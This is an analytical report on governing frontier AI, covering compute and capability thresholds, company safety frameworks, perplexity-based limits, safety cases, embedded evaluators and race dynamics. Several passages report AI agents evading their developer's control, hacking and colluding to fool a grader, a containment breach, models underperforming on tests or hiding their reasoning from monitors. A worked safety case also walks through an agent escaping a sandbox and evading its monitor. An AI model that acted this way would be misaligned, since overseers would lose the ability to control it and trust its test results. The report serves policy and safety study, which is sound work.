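A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it does not have to stop development. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that it considers just as capable.

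The main advantage of this measure is that developers know the figure before they start training. But Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call it coarse and would use it only as a floor, so that a large training run would bring a model under stricter rules but a small one would not exempt it.

One reason is that software keeps improving. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the EU's threshold.

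California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which may miss some of the most capable models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than that, often far less, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, adds that Anthropic has wanted the legal threshold lowered to 10²⁵ since June. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run, so which models it covers may depend on how a company counts the computation, and a law aimed at the most capable models should not depend on that.

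A limit on training also doesn't cover the computation a model uses once it is running. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and a user can have one attempt a task a hundred times and keep the best result. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that cooperated in July 2026 could do more together than any one could alone, yet adding agents does not change how much computation went into training. Compute would be a poor way to decide which developers must stop, though it is a reasonable way to decide which must test their models, because including a harmless one only leads to some unnecessary testing.

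### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Company frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, bases its thresholds on scenarios, such as someone with basic scientific training using a model to make a known biological weapon. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives such a person meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

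OpenAI tests indirectly for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a direct test would require volunteers to try to make one. Its staff ask the model to solve laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up, and have biologists try to get dangerous help from it. A panel then judges whether the results indicate that the model has reached the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing the model.

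In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a computer. As a precaution, it treated the model as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. One program picked out conversations about biology, and a second, slower one checked whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI could ban users who kept trying to get dangerous answers.

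The least reliable step is judging from a test result whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone who can answer questions about growing a virus may still fail at the laboratory bench, so the tests can overstate the danger. They can also understate it if the testers do not try hard enough to elicit the model's abilities or if the model deliberately underperforms. A capability threshold also covers only the dangers somebody has listed. OpenAI's 2025 framework had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. The July 2026 agents did hack, but a large group of agents organising to fool a grader fits none of those categories well.

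### Which companies still promise to halt

The frameworks of the three leading companies differ most in what happens when safeguards are not ready.

| Framework | Main dangers covered | Does it require a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Only a delay, if the company's leaders judge both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
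| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-improvement | Yes, at the "Critical" level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Not for training; release waits until an internal body accepts the case that the model is safe |

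Only OpenAI's text requires a halt to development. The halt applies at the "Critical" threshold, which is far above "High". In biology, for example, a Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen. The condition for resuming is fairly weak, because OpenAI itself decides which safeguards would be adequate. Anthropic had a firmer commitment to pause until it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

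OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed a breach of containment and was not triggered by a model's test score. A company that relies on its thresholds to decide when to stop may therefore miss more urgent reasons to stop.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The graders, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company on every criterion and supported each score with a quotation from the policy and an explanation.

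Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use. The gap between this combined best practice and the median company was widest in governance (75% versus 20%), which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown dangers, and their plans for loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. Companies typically wrote that they "may consider" pausing development.

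The scores measure distance from an ideal that SaferAI researchers had proposed earlier, so another organisation could reasonably have produced different numbers. They also cover only written policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. The finding about vague wording is more reliable, because anyone can check the quotations.

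Vagueness also matters more now that the policies have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise, so the law may favor developers with the vaguest policies.

### Deaths and dollars

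SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
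- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not require developers to withhold a model if its risk is too high.

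New York legislators went further at first. The RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act follows California's definition and removes the ban on releasing such models. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and takes effect in January 2027.

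An outcome threshold focuses on what people care about and does not go out of date as software improves. But officials can observe the outcome only after the harm has happened. Before then, somebody has to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and the law puts no number on those words. Britain's workplace safety regulator, by contrast, limits the risk of an accident of about the same size to 1 in 5,000 per year.

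The single-incident requirement also excludes harm that builds up gradually. The July 2026 attack involved agents evading their developer's control, but it fell far short of the law's damage threshold. SB 53 separately requires developers to report models that deceive them in ways that reveal a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether that duty covered the July agents. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking.

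### How the EU asks developers to decide

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers may also take account of how the model tends to behave or the estimated probability of harm. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so that the developer plans ahead.

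The developer then states which tiers it considers acceptable and why, leaving a safety margin for test errors and for safeguards that may stop working. If a test places the model one tier below unacceptable but could easily be off by a tier, the margin should rule the model out. When the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. It can add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

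This is a stricter duty than most company policies contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code, so each has agreed to stop when it finds a risk unacceptable. However, each company sets its own risk tiers, which weakens the duty. The EU's AI Office can question those tiers but has no agreed method to compare them with, because there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

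### Marginal risk

Several of the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded measure a model's danger relative to competitors' models. This is one form of a marginal risk test, which measures the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with textbooks, search engines and other AI. The test makes sense for a single decision, because if a terrorist can download an equally helpful model for free, withholding another one protects nobody.

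A rule that compares each new model with those already available lets the total risk rise over a series of decisions. Suppose each company accepts a model that raises the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic by up to a tenth, compared with the most dangerous model already available. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so after 24 releases that each raise the chance by the full tenth, it would be 1.1²⁴, or nearly ten, times what it was. At one release a month, that would take two years. Every company would have followed its rule, and no single release would account for the increase.

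A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for biology compares the model with the tools of 2021, so later AI models cannot make its help look smaller. SB 53 similarly disregards information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is not an AI model of this kind.

Another clause in OpenAI's framework weakens its fixed baseline. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. These conditions are better than none, but if two companies have such a clause, each can cite the other's last step to justify its own, and the increases in risk can add up even if no single one is "meaningful". A limit on the combined risk from all models would avoid this problem.

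### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies when the company observes or expects such a speed-up. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold like this. On November 5, 2026, METR published a best estimate of about twofold for the speed-up at Anthropic, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9. If a regulator had set the limit at a doubling, the best estimate would have put Anthropic at the limit, but the range would have included values far below and far above it.

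Five days later, the company said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not claim that its current models had already produced the required speed-up.

A threshold based on expectations gives a company time to build safeguards, which it may not have if it waits for proof. But it also leaves outsiders dependent on the company's forecast. METR had judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, and the redactions in METR's own report make the forecast hard to check. Because investors can sue over misleading statements, a company has some reason to be honest in a securities filing, though it may also want to exaggerate its progress to please them.

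Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that would make such judgments easier to check. They cover how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These causes of acceleration and safeguards against it may be easier to track from month to month than the acceleration itself.

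Anthropic continued its work after the threshold was met. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model until at least January. After training each model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and not a response to a security incident. The 14-day wait is short. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 9% in that time.

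### Perplexity as a speed limit

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would agree on a series of limits, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

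The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers run the model on text it was not trained on and record the probability it gave to each word that came next. Suppose it gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, the same as if the model had guessed at random among four words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often report its logarithm instead, called the loss.

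Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier. It covers a wide range of abilities in a single number, and it keeps improving long after models have mastered ordinary tests. Companies can also measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. That would give them a warning before the model does anything dangerous.

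However, perplexity does not measure how far a model exceeds human ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, although those models could hardly write a working program. A limit relative to human ability therefore needs a different scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum essay on the vertical axes of AI progress charts, argues that benchmarks have a similar defect, because they can rank models but a small gain in score may be a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

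Comparing different companies' models is also difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity scores depend on the text used and on how each model divides it into pieces. He still considers the measure highly useful, at least for tracking one company's models over time.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most straightforward is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures below, reported by 机器之心, compare OpenAI models by loss and by an index Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks.

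| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, while gains in their scores on a similar index had not sped up nearly as much.

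Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the limit. A developer could change the last stage of pretraining so that the model predicts text slightly worse, then make up the difference with reinforcement learning. Customers pay for what the finished model can do, so this would cost the company almost nothing. With an index of finished abilities, a company could make its model look worse only by selling a worse product or lying about it.

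His remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers the more dangerous stage. Anthropic uses thousands of practice tasks, and a mistake in how even one of them awards points can teach a model to cheat. In the company's automated tests, misaligned behaviour decreased as the pretrained model got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. The evidence is thin because it comes from four models made by one company. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the tests.

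OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it. Kaplan concedes that there are signs of this but expects the AI systems that monitor models to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with published weights and found that capability scores rose about half as fast among models with the same perplexity as they did at the frontier of such models. If the most advanced companies are similar, capping perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress, which would still be a substantial slowdown. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to those companies. With pretraining capped, companies would put more effort into everything else. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single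 AI Speed Limit*, notes that they could also use the time to find better training methods.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors, and the share of AI research that AI performs. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check them. Several measures are harder to game than one, but OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit or a penalty for crossing it. A combined system would also need a rule for cases like GPT-4.5 and o3, where which model counts as more advanced depends on the measure used.

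## Who must show that an AI system is safe, and who judges

A threshold has no effect until someone shows which side of it a model is on. Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply that evidence, and loses if it is lacking. A drug company bears this burden when it wants to sell a new medicine, but with most software the burden falls on whoever wants to stop the product.

### When the evidence is missing

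In 1937 an American medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress then required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she thought the safety data were inadequate. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug was still not on the American market in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked it to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval.

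A software company does not need permission to release a program, and the program's licence usually disclaims responsibility for faults. People who want to stop the program normally have to show that it has caused harm or violates a law. Recent AI laws have only partly changed this. California's SB 53, for example, does not require developers to show that the risk is low before they release a model.

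Suppose testers spend two weeks trying to get a new model to help them make a biological weapon, and fail. They can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or whether they asked badly. On this evidence, the company can release the model if critics have the burden of proving it dangerous, but has to keep testing if the company has the burden of proving it safe.

The outcome also depends on how strong the evidence must be. The 2023 open letter on pausing AI called for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts protect the accused by holding prosecutors to that standard. The letter would have required developers to meet it, which is about the heaviest burden anyone could place on them.

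The best reason for making developers show that their systems are safe is that they have the model, the training records and the staff who built it. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. If critics have to prove danger, a company may also be better off not looking for it. The drawback is that requiring developers to show safety delays useful systems. Critics of the FDA have long complained that patients who die waiting for a drug attract less attention than patients whom a drug injures. Similarly, people harmed by the delay of an AI system would attract less attention than people harmed by the system itself.

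### What a safety case contains

Engineers present this kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a company wants its staff to use a new coding agent on a closed network.

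The company starts by claiming that the agent has at most a 1% chance of reaching the internet over three months and 10,000 tasks on this network. It then breaks the claim into parts it can test. The agent would have to try to escape, get through the sandbox, and evade the system that monitors it and shuts it down.

The evidence comes from a separate test of each part. The agent made no escape attempt in 3,000 trial tasks, so the company can be 95% confident that it tries less than once in 1,000 tasks. Hired hackers failed to break the sandbox in 30 attempts, which puts the chance of success below 1 in 10. Staff staged 300 escapes and the monitoring system stopped them all, so it misses fewer than 1 in 100. At those limits, the expected number of escapes is:

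10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.01

A good safety case also states the reasons to doubt it. An agent capable of breaking out of the sandbox is probably also good at hiding from the monitors. If the monitors miss half of such agents, the expected number of escapes rises to 0.5, which means about a 39% chance of at least one. The agent may also have recognised the trial tasks as tests, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe. The company could respond by testing the monitors against agents that are already outside the sandbox, and by disguising the trials better.

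Even a sound case would apply only to this agent, network and period, not to a thousand agents working together or the company's next model. A case can also fail because one of its assumptions is false, as happened in September 2026 when OpenAI assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet.

### What current cases can support

In 2024 the researcher Joshua Clymer and his colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe by what they rely on. The simplest is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Once that stops being true, a developer can argue that its control measures would stop the model from causing one, or that the model would behave well even without those measures.

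Anthropic has published several such cases, and METR has reviewed them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the claim that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was "very low but not negligible". The claim also covered future models within a specified scope. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear.

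Two months later, METR rejected Anthropic's case about a different danger from the same model. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR saw unpublished material, including an internal review and some of the company's monitoring results. It objected to the staff survey's sample size, questions and framing, and found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. The claim may still have been true, since METR objected only to the support for it.

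These cases can support limited claims about existing models, mainly because those models still lack some dangerous abilities. That argument gets weaker with each generation of models. The arguments that would replace it depend on controls that have already failed at OpenAI, or on a model's good intentions, which nobody can yet verify.

### The objection that nobody can prove safety

The FDA approves drugs without proof that they will never do harm. Every drug has side effects, so the agency asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular illness at a particular dose. Companies often agree with it before a trial on what result would count as success. An AI developer with a similar duty to show safety would need sufficient evidence for a stated use, judged by a standard set in advance. Critics of restraint conclude that such a duty is a ban because nobody can prove that a complex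 program will never do harm, but the duty would not require that proof.

Judging safety for a specific use works less well for AI than for drugs, because a general-purpose model has no single use. A developer can still write separate safety cases for use by its own staff, for release with safeguards, and for publishing the weights. Publishing the weights would be the hardest to justify, because the safety case would have to cover everything anyone might later do with the model.

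Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but believes that the right choices can make them "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The complaint is fair for systems far more capable than today's. Requiring evidence of safety need not amount to a ban, as the FDA comparison shows, but developers may still be unable to supply that evidence when the possible harm is extinction.

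### Judges with no stake

After studying how physicists had judged the safety of their own collider, Adrian Kent concluded that experts with no stake in an experiment should take part in the decision. He also wanted people to agree on the acceptable risk, and to do the research, well before the experiment was due to start. Even honest people with a stake can get the answer wrong, because they may stop checking once they reach the answer they hoped for.

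Hiring a separate firm to check safety is not always enough. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems' safety case for the aircraft had missed the danger. An official review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. It also criticised QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, for failing to do its job properly.

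Independent judges are harder to find for frontier AI. Most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them, used to work there, or might want to work there in the future. A judge with no connection to the industry may not know which risks to check for.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do damage inside the company before release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the model alone. Apollo is preparing to offer embedded evaluation, so it would benefit from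 demand for it, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. He committed Anthropic to this at once and called on governments to require the same of other companies.

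Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) followed on September 18. It describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

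On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing their conclusions, but it can make them redact some sensitive information.

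Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should have expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but did accept free use of them. Accenture is in a more awkward position because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and would lose some of that work if they stopped trusting AI.

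### Evidence that the public cannot see

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR controlled the conclusions of the autumn study and Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, but METR had the right to say whether the company had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

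The same study gives an example of what redaction can hide. In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Brinsa writes, the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2. METR noticed the difference because it had access that readers of the public version lacked.

Anthropic said it removed details that could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason to withhold them, especially for people who want AI development to slow down. But Anthropic also benefits from the secrecy, and it decides what to withhold. A government agency could see the full evidence and keep it confidential, as bank regulators do.

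Amodei cites banking as the precedent. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, which must show them their records, and can order a bank to change its practices. METR has no such powers over Anthropic. Even regulators with these powers may fail to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

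### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for all AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

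- controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as in use, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

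The Accord had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
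| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The Accord's commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord extends outside checks to companies that had promised less than Anthropic, but it does not set a level of risk at which anyone must stop. If an auditor finds that the controls don't work, the company's own board decides what to do.

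The signatories and the administration disagree on what should come next. The text acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

### Amodei's proposals for a law

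On November 30 Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes. Two of them concern the speed of development. The others deal with evidence and judges:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
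- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.

The power to block training is the biggest change from the Accord, because somebody outside the company could stop a dangerous step before it happened. But the proposal seems to leave the burden of proof with the government, which would have to find that a model poses an unacceptable risk. If the tests were inconclusive, the model could go ahead, whereas under a rule like the one for drugs it would have to wait.

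Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points. The prospects for a law are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected Trump to veto any regulation they passed. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have also met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

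### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve the industry instead of the public. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees this in Amodei's plans. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all the September proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt practices it already has.

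Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that while working alongside its staff will eventually apply for a job there. If they earn as much, he argues, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

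Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

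METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports more than once in 2026, which is good evidence that its staff will say unwelcome things. This does not answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic was free to carry on regardless.

Karpf argues that bank supervision works only because the government requires it. He is right that voluntary access is weak, but the Enron case suggests that a legal requirement is not enough. American law required companies like Enron to have their accounts audited. Enron's auditor, Andersen, still failed, likely in part because Enron chose it, paid it, and in 2000 gave it more money for consulting and other services than for the audit. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. A law that only required AI companies to hire evaluators could create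 the same conflict of interest.

Karpf's broader claim, that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, is harder to defend. Amodei asked for government requirements in September, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Those requirements could be good rules even if they benefit his company. A company trying to capture its regulators would probably also ask for protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws, and Amodei opposes both protections.

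The concern about who drafts the rules is better founded. In December Amodei said that Anthropic's staff had turned his framework into federal legislative text after some congressional offices asked for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text and thought the team had gone further than it should have. Much of a law's effect depends on details such as which models count as "frontier" and what access an evaluator gets. Legislators often need technical help, but companies can explain the consequences of each choice without writing the text.

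Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more with its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm. The government would then not need to ask the industry for rules. But liability mostly applies after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Liability can reasonably be added to checks made beforehand, but it is a poor substitute for them where the harm is irreversible.

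The FDA gets nearly half of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates, including makers of drugs, medical devices and tobacco products. Critics regard these fees as a source of regulatory capture, but a drug company cannot pick its reviewer or withhold the trial data the law requires. AI companies could pay a similar levy to a public body that assigned the evaluators, saw the unredacted evidence and had the power to stop a training run.

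## The objection that competition between companies defeats restraint

No American agency has clear power to stop a training run, so for now restraint depends on companies that compete with one another. If one company takes six extra months to make a new model safe, customers move to a rival with a better product, investors grow impatient, and researchers who want to work on the most capable models leave. Officials start going to the new leader for advice about AI. A less careful company builds the same system anyway, so the delay may even leave the world in more danger.

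According to *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a critical reply, Anthropic holds that the world needs a pause but that Anthropic cannot pause alone, because less cautious developers would carry on. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that safety is expensive, so companies can afford it only if they have a lead and some market power. He argues that if the leaders paused, the laggards would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, a company that works for the AI industry, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

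Even without rivals, an AI company's shareholders would accept more risk than the public would. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality, and the usual example is a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river. The company that first builds a powerful AI system keeps the profit, while a disaster would fall on everyone. If the company is worth $1 trillion and the disaster does $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose at most a tenth of that. Competition adds to the risk by giving companies a reason to hurry.

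### A race between two companies

Imagine two companies competing to build a system worth 100 to whichever finishes first. Each can be careful or rush. If they take equal care, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that rushes alone wins 90% of the time. A winner that rushed causes a disaster with probability 10%, a careful winner with probability 2%, and a disaster destroys the prize. A company that rushes against a careful rival can therefore expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81. The same calculation gives the other figures:

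| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 49 | 9.8 |
| The company rushes | 81 | 45 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush. They end up with 45 each and a 10% chance of disaster, instead of the 49 each and 2% chance they would have had if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A company that is careful anyway ends up with 35.2 less and lowers the chance of disaster only from 10% to 9.2%, because its rival will probably win.

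So far, a disaster costs the companies nothing except the prize. Suppose it also costs each of them an amount D, whoever causes it. Against a careful rival, care is now the better choice if:

49 − 0.02D > 81 − 0.092D, which means D is more than about 444

Against a rival that rushes, rushing is still better if:

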